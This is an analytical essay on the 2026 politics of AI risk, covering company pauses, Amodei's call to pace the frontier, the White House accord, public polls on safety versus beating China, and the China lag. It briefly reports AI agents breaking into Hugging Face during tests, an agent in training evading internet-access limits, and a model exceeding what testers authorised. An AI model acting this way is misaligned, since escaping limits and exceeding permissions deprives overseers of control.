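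It's also hard to say how much these accidents should raise anyone's estimate of *d*. They are good evidence that companies can lose control of their agents for a while, but much weaker evidence about extinction. They happened in hacking tests, where developers ask models to behave like attackers, so someone could reasonably conclude that the companies need to isolate their tests better and can otherwise carry on. Bad luck is a poor explanation, though, because two leading companies had repeated failures within months. Outsiders can't calculate a failure rate without knowing how many tests went as planned.

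The break-in fits Birkland's idea of a focusing event better than ChatGPT does, because it was sudden and harmed a particular company. But the public only learned later who was responsible, and the details took six weeks to appear, so politicians never had one moment when everybody knew what had happened.

### The appeals

Employees of AI companies called for a slower pace in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *Pacing* means slowing the development of *frontier models*, the most capable general models at a given time, so that safety work can keep up.

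Amodei was also worried about *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. He wrote that this was "starting to happen across the industry". He proposed three steps:

- Independent evaluators should work inside the AI companies.
- The companies should coordinate how fast they advance.
- Governments should cooperate worldwide.

Anthropic committed only to bringing in evaluators, which a company can do alone. In CSET's terms, this is an instalment cost because the company accepts continuing checks. Coordinating the pace is much harder because any company that cheats could gain on the others, and agreements between competitors to hold back products can break competition law. Worldwide cooperation requires agreement between governments that distrust each other, and Amodei wanted democracies to slow down only as far as they could without losing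 their lead over China.

Sam Altman replied that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would bring in evaluators too. In 2023 he had complained that the pause letter lacked technical detail, but OpenAI's agents had since attacked Hugging Face, which may well have changed his mind. Elon Musk posted "Dario is right" without committing xAI to anything. Mark Zuckerberg implied on 15 September that the whole industry didn't need to slow down, and said Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns.

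Self-interest could explain each of these answers. A leading company may like a coordinated slowdown because it preserves the lead. A company that is behind may oppose one for the same reason, or welcome the time to catch up. But commercial position can't fully explain how Musk and Zuckerberg answered, since both ran companies that were trying to catch up and they gave different answers. An employee who publicly asks for a slowdown usually risks more than a chief executive who posts three words, though less than Geoffrey Hinton did when he left Google.

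### What the companies stopped

Companies had already begun to pause some work before Amodei's essay appeared:

| Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Training to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks, as it announced on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned training run of this type | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Cyber tests with outsiders, and some riskier training | Several weeks, as it reported on 31 August |
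| OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | From late September, until it had more safeguards |
| OpenAI | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved, after a planned date in October |

The September pause followed an incident on the 20th, when an agent in training got around limits on its internet access. OpenAI stopped that training run first, then the other work. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that GPT-6.1 Astra had not reliably kept to what testers authorised it to do.

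These pauses are better evidence of real concern than the statements of 2023, because the companies gave up working time. The Future of Life Institute had argued in 2023 that laboratories felt too much competitive pressure to stop unless they all stopped together, but OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some work without waiting for others. An accident gives a company reasons to pause that don't depend on its rivals, such as legal liability and the risk that it will soon happen again.

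But the August pauses lasted weeks, and much of the companies' work continued during them. OpenAI restarted its large training run on 28 August. On 1 September it announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity on its own scale of dangers, and two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers, with the most dangerous abilities restricted. For the pause in late September, OpenAI set a condition rather than a fixed length. This was stricter on paper, but OpenAI itself judged whether it had met the condition. In early December the companies were still pressing ahead with more advanced models, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

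### Washington's answer

Trump responded to the calls for a slowdown the day after Amodei's essay. Chen, writing in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* and drawing on Reuters, reports that Trump spoke of "very negative forces" warning about things that would never happen. He accepted the need for some guardrails, but said that America was leading China, that he wanted to keep it that way, and that whoever won the AI race "wins". That last claim is true only if the winner can control what it has built, and the summer's accidents had raised doubts about that.

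House Speaker Mike Johnson said the same day that Congress wouldn't lead the way on AI safety rules. He too accepted that AI needed guardrails to stop it running out of control, but called losing America's edge over China a "national security threat". These two concerns are compatible, and a law might address both. A duty to report accidents, for instance, would take American companies almost no time.

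On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip company Nvidia. It asks each company to have:

- internal controls on its AI work
- an external auditor
- a committee of its board responsible for the subject

Trump also promised to name an official to oversee the accord, and he encouraged the industry to police itself. He called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force, so a company that ignores its external auditor breaks no law. The auditors are still an improvement on the White House commitments of 2023, which didn't specify who would check whether companies kept their promises. On the day of the signing, Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, a word he had also used in his June order.

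By November he sounded slightly more open to rules, saying he didn't mind guardrails but feared they might leave the United States in a "deep second position". Within four months he had signed a voluntary order, allowed a compulsory recall and agreed to a voluntary accord, so his actions had been less consistent than his speeches. The recall was the toughest of the three measures, and it came before the public knew of any break-in. This doesn't fit well with the idea that accidents make governments cautious while new capabilities only raise both fears. The accidents had more effect on the companies than on the president.

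Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, wanted to go much further, proposing a law that would permanently ban superintelligence and calling for the government to treat AI development as a national emergency. In a Senate speech he called it "insane" to keep building a technology that many experts thought nobody could control. Unlike the ban in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement, his had no conditions for lifting it. An American law would not by itself stop developers in China.

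### The position in December

Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, after two years in which Republican majorities mostly supported faster innovation. AP lists the leading proposals: federal safety standards, continuous independent testing of frontier models, mandatory incident reporting, more transparency about high-risk models, and a "kill switch" that would let companies shut down their own systems. Some of the bills have Republican sponsors. A new group called Irreplaceable is spending more than a million dollars on a campaign to halt all frontier development, modelled on the 1980s nuclear freeze movement. Polls show wide public support for human control of AI.

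Agreement on a law is still some way off. Members of Congress disagree, as they did in 2025, on whether federal rules should replace state rules, and Trump can veto any bill they pass. Owen Daniels of CSET suggested that Democrats might do better to build on the White House's March 2026 proposals, which dealt with children, electricity prices, copyright and censorship. Those subjects have little to do with agents that escape control, so Congress could pass a compromise on them without addressing the problem that made AI an urgent issue.

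Competition with China, which companies had often used as an argument against rules, also helped supporters of regulation that week. Senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, over concerns that advanced chips might have reached Beijing. Senator Elizabeth Warren concluded that technology companies couldn't police themselves and that Congress had to pass laws.

Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, made the fullest attempt to address both fears together. He is the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, and he spoke in early December at a "shadow hearing" that the committee's Democrats organised on their own. According to the Indian news agency IANS, he called it a "great irony" that the risks were enormous whether America won or lost.

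If America lost, he argued, Chinese surveillance would become normal around the world, cyber-attacks would cripple vital services, and Congress would be unable to regulate or tax the AI people used, because the best models would be Chinese. If America won by simply accelerating, he also warned, millions of people might lose their livelihoods, terrorists might build biological weapons, and humans might lose control of AI. He wanted the two countries to keep competing, but under shared limits.

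At an earlier shadow hearing, he had said a treaty should include a worldwide pause on recursive self-improvement and AGI, compulsory kill switches and audits, and checks that could show whether China was complying. He conceded that a comprehensive treaty was unlikely soon with Trump in office, even though the United States and China had agreed in September to hold talks on AI. In the meantime, he wanted China to stop its companies' models from automating cyber-attacks, and both countries to restrict access to advanced models for biology.

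Khanna is persuasive that neither fear cancels the other. His case for staying ahead is weaker where it rests on cyber-attacks. He noted that attackers were already using freely downloadable Chinese models with few safeguards, and called this a strong reason for America to keep its lead. A better American model can help defenders find flaws first, as Mythos did, but it doesn't stop attackers from using the Chinese models. Only Beijing could make Chinese developers add safeguards to future models, and it can't recall the copies already downloaded.

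## What people choose when the two fears conflict

Khanna wanted Americans to take both fears seriously, and polls from 2025 and 2026 suggest that most already do. Some pollsters also asked which fear should take priority when a step that makes AI safer could cause the country to lose its lead.

### The polls of September 2026

From 13 to 15 September 2026, just after Amodei published his essay, the London firm Public First questioned 2,064 American adults online for Politico. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) divides the answers by people's votes in the 2024 presidential election:

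| View | All adults | Trump voters | Harris voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| There is a significant risk that it will | 20% | 17% | 26% |
| There is a moderate risk that it will | 26% | 27% | 29% |
| *At least a moderate risk (sum)* | 63% | 61% | 72% |
| Pause AI development to reduce the risks | 48% | 44% | 58% |
| Continue AI development | 31% | 40% | 28% |
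| Don't know whether to pause or continue | 22% | 16% | 13% |

Most voters on both sides saw at least a moderate risk, but Harris voters favoured a pause by 30 points and Trump voters by only four. Among all adults, at least 15% saw such a risk but didn't choose a pause. Fear of falling behind may be part of the reason. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes Politico's summary that respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind. Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead over China and other countries.

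The 63% figure includes everyone who chose "moderate", and some of them may not have thought hard about extinction. Only 37% considered the risk significant or the disaster almost certain.

In a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC from 24 to 28 September, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. Protecting workers ranked about as high, but slightly under half said the same about competing with China. Because people rated each concern separately, the poll shows which ones they considered more important but not what they would give up for them.

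In the same poll, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the speed was about right and 8% wanted it to go faster. About three-quarters of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 86% of adults would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, while 9% opposed the idea. Asked what American companies should do, 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down.

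Quinnipiac also found that 73% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. 52% worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about AI agents acting on their own. Someone who mainly fears hostile people with powerful AI can see a reason to stay ahead of them, so fear of disaster is not always a reason to slow down.

The September polls also suggest that the break-ins by AI agents did not sharply change opinion about AI's effect on daily life. The share expecting AI to do more harm than good in people's daily lives was 53%, little different from when Quinnipiac asked in March. The share who think AI is moving too fast has not obviously risen either. It was about 60% of voters in January, according to Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026), and 71% of Americans in an Economist/YouGov poll in May, according to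 Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). These pollsters used different questions and samples, which could hide a small change, but a jump like the one in 2023 would probably have shown. The break-ins may still have changed what people think about extinction or loss of control, as distinct from daily life.

### Most people want both safety and the lead

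In 2025, Gallup surveyed Americans about both fears for a think tank founded by Eric Schmidt, the Special Competitive Studies Project. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9% wanted the fastest possible development even if it meant fewer rules. Yet 79% thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries.

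These groups must overlap heavily. If 80% of a sample hold one view and 79% hold another, at least 59% hold both, because the two figures together exceed 100% by 59 points. So the two fears don't belong to separate groups of people, at least among the public. Most Americans want to lead, and most would accept slower progress to keep safety rules.

Republicans and older adults place more importance on American leadership in AI than Democrats and younger adults do. Pew Research Center found in June 2026 that 43% of adults thought it was extremely or very important, including 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats. The share was 26% among adults under 30 and 56% among those aged 65 and over.

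Thinking that China is ahead in AI doesn't seem to make people want America to lead. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to think China was more advanced, by 43% to 30%, yet they cared less about leading. A politician who warns that China has overtaken America may be telling many Democrats something they already believe and are not very worried about.

People who are more familiar with AI think American leadership in it is more important, but they are no more worried about Chinese leadership, according to RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025). In the spring 2025 survey of 2,000 adults, 72% rated the importance of American leadership at 6 or higher on a scale from 0 to 10, and the same share gave at least a 6 for how concerned they would be if China led. RAND suggests that the worry comes from general attitudes to China, while the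 wish to lead has more to do with the opportunities people see in AI.

This counts somewhat against the idea that visible advances make the public fear China's progress in AI. If they did, the people who followed those advances most closely should be the most worried. But RAND surveyed people only once, so a major advance could still have raised everyone's fear by a similar amount.

People who fear AI can also want more of it in the armed forces. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) reports a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States and China, about six military uses of AI that differed in how deadly they were and how much control people kept. The researchers had expected respondents who saw AI as risky to be less supportive, but those respondents were more supportive. They may have wanted their own side to have a dangerous technology before an enemy did, or they may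 simply have believed that AI was powerful, which would make it seem both risky and useful in war. The survey can't separate these explanations, but either is compatible with one person holding both fears.

### A forced choice in seven countries

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) took a different approach in December 2025, using a *conjoint experiment* described in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In this kind of experiment, people choose between made-up proposals whose features vary at random, which lets researchers work out how much each feature affects the choices. The experiment included 14,239 people in seven countries, with at least 2,000 in each.

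Every proposal had three features:

- It aimed mainly at innovation or at public safety.
- It put the government or technology companies in charge.
- It set rules nationally or internationally.

People read about the benefits and risks of AI at work, in policing and in war. For each use, they compared pairs of proposals for regulating it, chose one from each pair and rated both from 1 to 7. One pair might set a safety-first proposal with national rules run by companies against an innovation-first proposal with international rules run by governments. A respondent who cared about safety but distrusted companies would have to decide which concern mattered more.

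Safety mattered most in people's choices. They chose proposals that put safety first about 56% of the time and those that put innovation first about 44% of the time, a 12-point gap. The other two features had about a quarter as much effect. But many pairs contained two safety-first proposals or two innovation-first ones, and choices between those don't show which aim people preferred. If the features were evenly mixed, safety-first proposals must have won about 60% of the time against innovation-first ones.

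That preference is clear but much weaker than Gallup's 80% to 9%. Respondents who clicked through quickly would have pulled the result towards 50%, and some people chose a proposal for its other features. The wording probably mattered too, because "innovation" sounds attractive by itself, while Gallup's fast option explicitly meant fewer safety rules.

The countries differed:

| Country | Aim | Who should be in charge | Level of the rules |
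|---|---|---|---|
| Britain and Germany | Safety, strongly | Government | International |
| United States | Safety, strongly | Government | No clear preference |
| Brazil | Safety, less strongly | Companies, slightly | International |
| South Africa | Safety, less strongly | No clear preference | International |
| India | Safety, modestly | No clear preference | International |
| China | No clear preference | Government | National |

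Chinese respondents also leaned towards safety, but if they had no preference, chance would still produce a lean of that size about 7% of the time. Yet China was among the countries where people most strongly agreed that AI needed regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg think people in China and India may put more weight on growth through technology. Chinese respondents may also have hesitated to give answers that seemed to criticise official policy.

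Only the American and Chinese publics didn't favour international rules. Lundgren and Tallberg compare this with trade and environmental policy, where opinion tends to follow a country's competitive position. If that is right, support for shared rules is weakest in the two countries whose agreement matters most. We can't infer from the experiment what people there would think of a particular treaty, because "international" rules could mean rules with allies or with a rival. Across the seven countries, people favoured international rules more clearly for military AI than for AI at work or in policing.

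### How wording changes the answer

Support for halting the development of stronger AI ranges from 21% to 67% in American polls taken within a year of each other. Most of the difference probably comes from the alternative each question offered.

In Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025), 1,509 adults said whether they supported a temporary pause on systems that could outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations were in place. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026, and made them choose between pairs of policies. Its "ban" was really a pause, since it would end once research had proved stronger systems safe. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) and Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* asked more generally about speed and care:

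| Poll | Cautious option | Alternative | Chose caution | Chose the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axios, 2025 | Develop AI slowly and get it right first time | Develop it quickly, even with mistakes | 77% | 23% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Develop AI carefully to manage risks | Advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% | About 20% |
| Verasight, July–August 2025 | Support a temporary pause | Oppose it | 67% | 16% |
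| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A ban until stronger AI is proven safe | No regulation | 63% | 17% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | The same ban | Required safety standards | 21% | 66% |

The two AI Policy Institute results come from the same survey, so a change in opinion can't explain the gap. When the only other choice was no regulation, 63% preferred a ban. When people could choose mandatory safety standards instead, support for a ban fell by two-thirds. Many people who say they support a pause may therefore want strict rules and would settle for a pause if they couldn't get them. Quinnipiac's results fit this, because more people chose slowing down than stopping when offered both.

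Merely mentioning China doesn't seem to change much. Fox's respondents chose care by about the same margin as those in the Axios poll, which named no rival. But Fox's careful option didn't say that America might fall behind, so a voter could choose it and still hope America would win.

*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports a survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling company Change Research from 3 to 7 April 2026. A majority preferred stricter AI rules even if these might let China take the lead, and more Republicans supported regulation than opposed it. The company had found a similar majority in March 2025, when most voters also supported slowing China's AI development.

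In an older poll, from 2024 or earlier, the conservative polling group America's New Majority Project found that raising the threat of Chinese leadership increased support for the fastest possible development by 14 points, to 33%, though half still wanted limits. This was a larger effect than GovAI's article about staying ahead of China had in 2018. A shift of that size wouldn't defeat a safety standard that starts with 80% support, but it could defeat a pause that starts with 48%.

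A pollster could ask about at least three different pauses:

- **A pause in general.** Verasight's question was of this type. Respondents could imagine everyone stopping, so they didn't have to think about a rival gaining ground.
- **A pause while China continues.** This makes it more likely that China overtakes America, so people should support it only if they fear disaster enough to accept that.
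- **A pause by agreement with China.** This should seem less risky, but only to people who expect China to keep its word.

People may not distinguish between the last two in practice. America's New Majority Project found that 74% of respondents doubted China would keep an agreement on AI. Someone with that doubt could answer a question about a joint pause as if America would be pausing alone. A good test would give each version to a random group, and give a fourth group a version in which inspectors could check that China had stopped. If support were much higher in the fourth group, people would mostly be objecting to trusting China. Otherwise, they would have some other objection to pausing. The AI Policy Institute found 55% in favour of international coordination and 26% against, but its question was about working with allies, so it didn't test whether people would trust China.

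Politico's 48% for a pause is lower than Verasight's 67%, even though people had more reason to worry after the summer of 2026. Politico offered "continue" as a positive choice and asked about competition with other countries in the same survey, which may have reminded people of the downsides of a pause. Opinion may also have become more partisan. Trump attacked calls for a slowdown on 13 September, the day the polling began. Public First (2025) had found Trump voters more likely to support slowing AI research, though it asked a different question.

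### Who paid for the polls

Many of these polls come from groups that want a particular answer. The Future of Life Institute reported that 64% of Americans wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until it was proven safe, based on a survey of 2,000 adults in autumn 2025. Another of these groups, the AI Policy Institute, supports regulation. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes a poll commissioned by a coalition of musicians, actors and writers whose work AI threatens.

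The direction of their results is still believable, because pollsters with other interests also found that people prefer caution. These include Fox News and Gallup, which was working for a think tank concerned with winning the technology race. Even America's New Majority Project, which warned about China, found that most people didn't want the fastest development. The exact percentages are less reliable. For example, the AI Policy Institute found 86% agreement that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed "off switch", but it mentioned no drawbacks, and people tend to agree with statements that sound sensible.

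The polls also differ on which age group is more worried. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 73% of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those under 35. In the AP-NORC poll, concern was higher among adults under 30 than among those over 60. The AI Policy Institute recruited people who had signed up to take online surveys, and young people who do that may be unusually comfortable with technology. It's also possible that older people dislike AI in general while younger people worry about its speed because they expect to compete with it for work.

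### A fear that few people vote on

Pollsters for the magazine The Argument surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. The magazine's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues.

Exactly a quarter of all voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but didn't make AI a priority. About 2% thought extinction was likely and did make AI a priority, or about one in fourteen of those expecting extinction. Among everyone else, about one in eighteen made AI a priority. Rounding could change these fractions a good deal because the numbers are so small, but believing that AI would end humanity seems to have made people hardly more likely to treat it as a political priority.

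Some respondents may have given pollsters a gloomy answer that doesn't affect how they act. Others may believe it but see nothing that a politician could do. Lakshya Jain, who runs The Argument's polling, thinks the danger stays theoretical until people see effects in their own lives. He compares it to abortion, where polls showed that ending the constitutional right would be unpopular, but how badly it would hurt Republicans wasn't clear until the Supreme Court ended it in 2022. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that it would take a crisis to make AI a priority.

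Voters also have more immediate problems. In Strength In Numbers' *Poll* (2026), taken in September, 38% called prices the country's most important problem, and 59% put them in their top three. AI may start to affect how people vote through everyday concerns like these before the risk of extinction does. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 49% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area and only 21% supported them, while 41% of people with jobs were at least somewhat worried about losing work to AI. A candidate who promises to block a data centre may win votes from people who have never thought about losing control of AI. Blocking data centres could slow AI development, but it wouldn't make any model safer.

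When voters give AI low priority, they have less influence over AI policy, even if a large majority agrees. If a senator votes against safety standards that 86% of people support, few of those people will change their vote because of it, but an AI company that opposes the standards has a strong reason to reward the senator. The low priority may also give politicians some freedom to slow the AI race, because few voters are likely to punish them for that either.

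Many voters also don't know which party to reward. In the AP-NORC poll, about four in ten trusted neither party on AI, and only about half of Republicans and Democrats thought their own party was better on it. Two-thirds disapproved of how Trump was handling AI. But 63% disapproved of his presidency overall in the Strength In Numbers poll, so much of the disapproval on AI may reflect opinions of Trump rather than of his AI policy.

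People who agree that AI needs rules can also disagree about who should make them. The voters Fox polled split almost evenly between the technology industry, state governments and Congress, and few chose the president. Yet Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found that 43% of respondents thought rules drafted by the industry would mainly benefit the companies, and only 9% thought they would mainly protect the public.

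Politicians, officials and company managers may also be more willing than the average voter to accept risk for the sake of progress. Lundgren and Tallberg found that respondents with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs still preferred safety to innovation, but less strongly than everyone else did. Politicians, officials and managers mostly come from this group.

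## Would slowing down mean falling behind China, and can talks change that?

Most Americans would accept slower AI progress in return for safety, but some change their minds when a pollster warns that China could take the lead. Dario Amodei set a similar condition when he called for a slowdown. In a September essay quoted by GovAI researcher Zilan Qian, he wrote that pacing would be "limited by the lead that US companies have" over authoritarian governments. If democracies slowed by more than that, he thought, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead.

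The case against slowing down needs four claims to be true:

1. China is close behind.
2. Chinese companies would keep up their speed if American ones slowed.
3. A slowdown long enough to be useful would therefore cost America its lead.
4. A Chinese lead would be worse than the dangers the slowdown avoided.

### How far behind is China?

Most estimates put China roughly half a year behind the US. Epoch AI bases its estimate on an index that combines many tests. The careers charity 80,000 Hours gives a similar figure based on dozens of tests in *China’s AI runs on American chips*, and quotes David Sacks's view that the lead is so short that "every month counts". Britain's AISI has estimated the gap for Chinese models that anyone can download, according to NDTV. Amodei gave his own estimate in a second essay on 30 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

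| Who | China's lag | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Many tests of public models |
| 80,000 Hours | 6.5 months | Dozens of tests |
| AISI | 4 to 7 months, after 6 to 10 for most of 2025 | Cyber tasks only |
| Sacks | 6 to 9 months | His own judgement |
| Amodei | Rarely more than 6 to 12 months | His own judgement |

These figures aren't fully independent, because analysts often reuse one another's data. Stanford HAI's latest report gives a different impression. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) took it to mean that Chinese models had largely erased the American lead in quality. But a small difference in test scores can represent several months of work, especially on tests where the best models all score near the maximum.

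Epoch AI measures the American lead by the dates when companies release their models. American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly, so in a December 2026 analysis the newsletter ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead.

All these are also estimates of how long ago American models were as good as Chinese models are now. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 cares instead about how long one country takes to match the other's capabilities. How long China will take to match today's best American models depends on how many chips it can get in the coming year, which no test of existing models can measure.

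China is therefore close behind, but the range matters a lot for policy. A three-month slowdown would use up three-quarters of a four-month lead but only about a fifth of a 14-month one.

### Why following is easier than leading

According to ChinaTalk's analysis of how a slowdown by American companies would affect Chinese AI, China is six to seven months behind now, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese companies couldn't learn from American ones.

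The longer figure comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. IFP estimates that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the leading Chinese ones, even after counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how AI performance has risen with computing power in the past, IFP estimates that this advantage should give America a lead of about 13 months. It then estimates, partly from DeepSeek's published experiments, that distillation lets Chinese companies make up about 6.5 of those months. That leaves a lead of about 6.5 months, close to what Epoch AI measured.

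To distil a model, a developer sends it huge numbers of questions, records the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This avoids much of the trial and error that DeepSeek's R1 needed in training, because the developer can start with good answers.

Anthropic claimed in September 2026 that a campaign by Alibaba had involved 151 million exchanges with Anthropic's models, mostly about software engineering and other long tasks. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI also accused people linked to Moonshot, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models. Moonshot had earlier denied that distillation explained the gains in its Kimi K3 model and credited changes to the model's design. Anthropic competes with these companies and wants them to face stricter rules, so outsiders should check its figures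 before relying on them.

ChinaTalk prefers to describe catching up as "drafting", a cycling term for riding close behind someone to meet less wind. A company a few months behind can buy training material after its price has dropped, use methods that a competitor has already shown to work, or steal secrets. Epoch AI adds that one company's breakthrough can persuade others that it is possible, so they put more effort into it. Within seven months, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, although DeepMind had published limited information. A visible advance can therefore help rivals catch up as well as frighten them.

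Chinese companies might be close behind because they use their chips more cleverly, and DeepSeek's V3 was efficient. But ChinaTalk doubts that companies with fewer chips find such improvements faster, since they can run fewer experiments, and American companies can copy Chinese methods too.

The 6.5-month figure is a rough estimate. ChinaTalk acknowledges that evidence on distillation is scarce and that other estimates vary considerably. It also suspects that drafting as a whole helps China more than distillation alone, which would make China more dependent on American progress than IFP's figure suggests.

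### Using less computing power

ChinaTalk considers two ways of slowing down. In one, American companies accept limits on their computing power or on using AI to automate AI research. In the other, they keep developing at full speed but wait longer before releasing each model.

A limit on computing power costs less than it might seem, because each further step in performance takes several times as much computing power as the last. IFP's figures allow a rough calculation. An advantage of 16 times is four doublings, so if every doubling is worth the same amount of time, each is worth about 3.25 months. The table shows the lead that would eventually result from different advantages, under two assumptions about drafting:

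| American advantage in computing power | Lead without drafting | Lead if drafting wins back half | Lead if drafting always wins back 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 times (China loses a quarter of its supply) | 14 months | 7 months | 8 months |
| 16 times (now) | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 8 times (America gives up half) | 10 months | 5 months | 3 months |
| 4 times (America gives up three-quarters) | 6.5 months | 3 months | None |

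The last column is too pessimistic for small leads, because a follower can't copy a model that the leader hasn't built. The column before it is probably closer to the truth. If so, American companies could give up half their computing power and lose less than two months of their lead. ChinaTalk likewise concludes that such limits would shrink America's lead but probably not eliminate it.

The calculation doesn't cover limits on automated research, which might reduce the lead more. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that AI's growing ability to build its successors was the main reason progress had become so much faster since the summer. In November he proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help develop the next one. He estimated the lead at six to 12 months, so one wait would use up between a sixth and a half of it. The actual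 loss would be smaller, because researchers could carry on with older models. But a company that finished several models a year would have to wait several times, and the delays could add up.

Anthropic has imposed a much shorter wait of 14 days on itself. It also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, about a fifth of a seven-month lead.

### Delaying releases

A release delay affects the lead differently because it also delays Chinese companies' chance to copy new American models. Suppose copying puts Chinese companies six months ahead of where they would otherwise be, and American companies hold each model back for an extra six months. Chinese companies then lose about six months' worth of new models to learn from. ChinaTalk expects the real American lead, counting unreleased models, to stay about the same or even grow.

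In the first months of the delay, American companies would release nothing new while Chinese companies were still learning from the last models. People outside the companies might think China was catching up, and their fear of falling behind could grow even though the real lead had not shrunk.

Release delays give testers time to find out whether criminals could misuse a model, and give defenders time to prepare, but they do much less to prevent an accident like the one at Hugging Face. ChinaTalk doesn't count them as pacing, because capabilities keep growing inside the companies.

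The benefit of delaying releases also depends on Chinese companies still being able to copy American models. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect mass copying. Anthropic says early evidence suggests these measures have cut the data that copiers collect by 90 to 99%. In OpenAI's tests, the success rate of attempts to recover hidden reasoning fell from 54% to less than 1%. If these defences hold, America's lead should grow, but a release delay would no longer slow China much, so America would lose that lead faster in a slowdown.

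ChinaTalk doubts that the defences will hold completely. Chinese resellers offer access to Claude through foreign computers, and some of them also sell their customers' questions and Claude's answers as training data. Coding is especially hard to protect, because a model that edits files and runs tests on a customer's computer reveals each step it takes. In a discussion published by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), one speaker accepted that America probably couldn't stop distillation and wanted to cut off the computing power that Chinese companies need for the rest of their training.

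### Would Chinese companies keep going?

If American AI progress slowed, Chinese companies might slow down too, even without choosing to. The mtslive blog post *America First* argues that companies that depend on American models can keep up with American progress but couldn't take the lead once it slows. A Chinese company in the lead would have to do its own research with far fewer chips.

Events in late 2026 offer some evidence of this dependence. After a security scandal at Nvidia, the US Commerce Department began requiring licences for foreign data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reports IFP's estimate that chips rented abroad make up nearly a quarter of China's supply and smuggled ones another fifth. VOA reports that Zhipu's next big model, which the company had expected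 to release in November, was late and might not appear before the first quarter of 2027. A person familiar with Moonshot's work thought losing all foreign computing power could lengthen the time between its major models from about six months to more than a year.

These reports show that Chinese companies can't simply choose how fast to go, though they rely partly on anonymous sources, and the companies may have had other reasons for delay. The reports also concern American chip controls, so they don't show what China would do if American companies slowed down and Chinese companies kept their present supply of chips.

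This dependence may not last. AFP reports in The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* that the restrictions could speed up the switch to Chinese chips and make it hard to reverse. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by VOA, called 2027 a critical year for learning whether Chinese hardware can support long training runs. A slowdown might therefore threaten America's lead less while China still lacks good chips than it would several years later.

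Nothing suggests that China would slow down just because America did. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the leading country can pause while the country behind it sprints. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* argues that Amodei's plan assumes this situation and relies on chip controls to make the sprint fail. In the model, the country behind stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, so evidence of danger might change China's choice more than a shortage of chips would.

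### Would a Chinese lead be worse?

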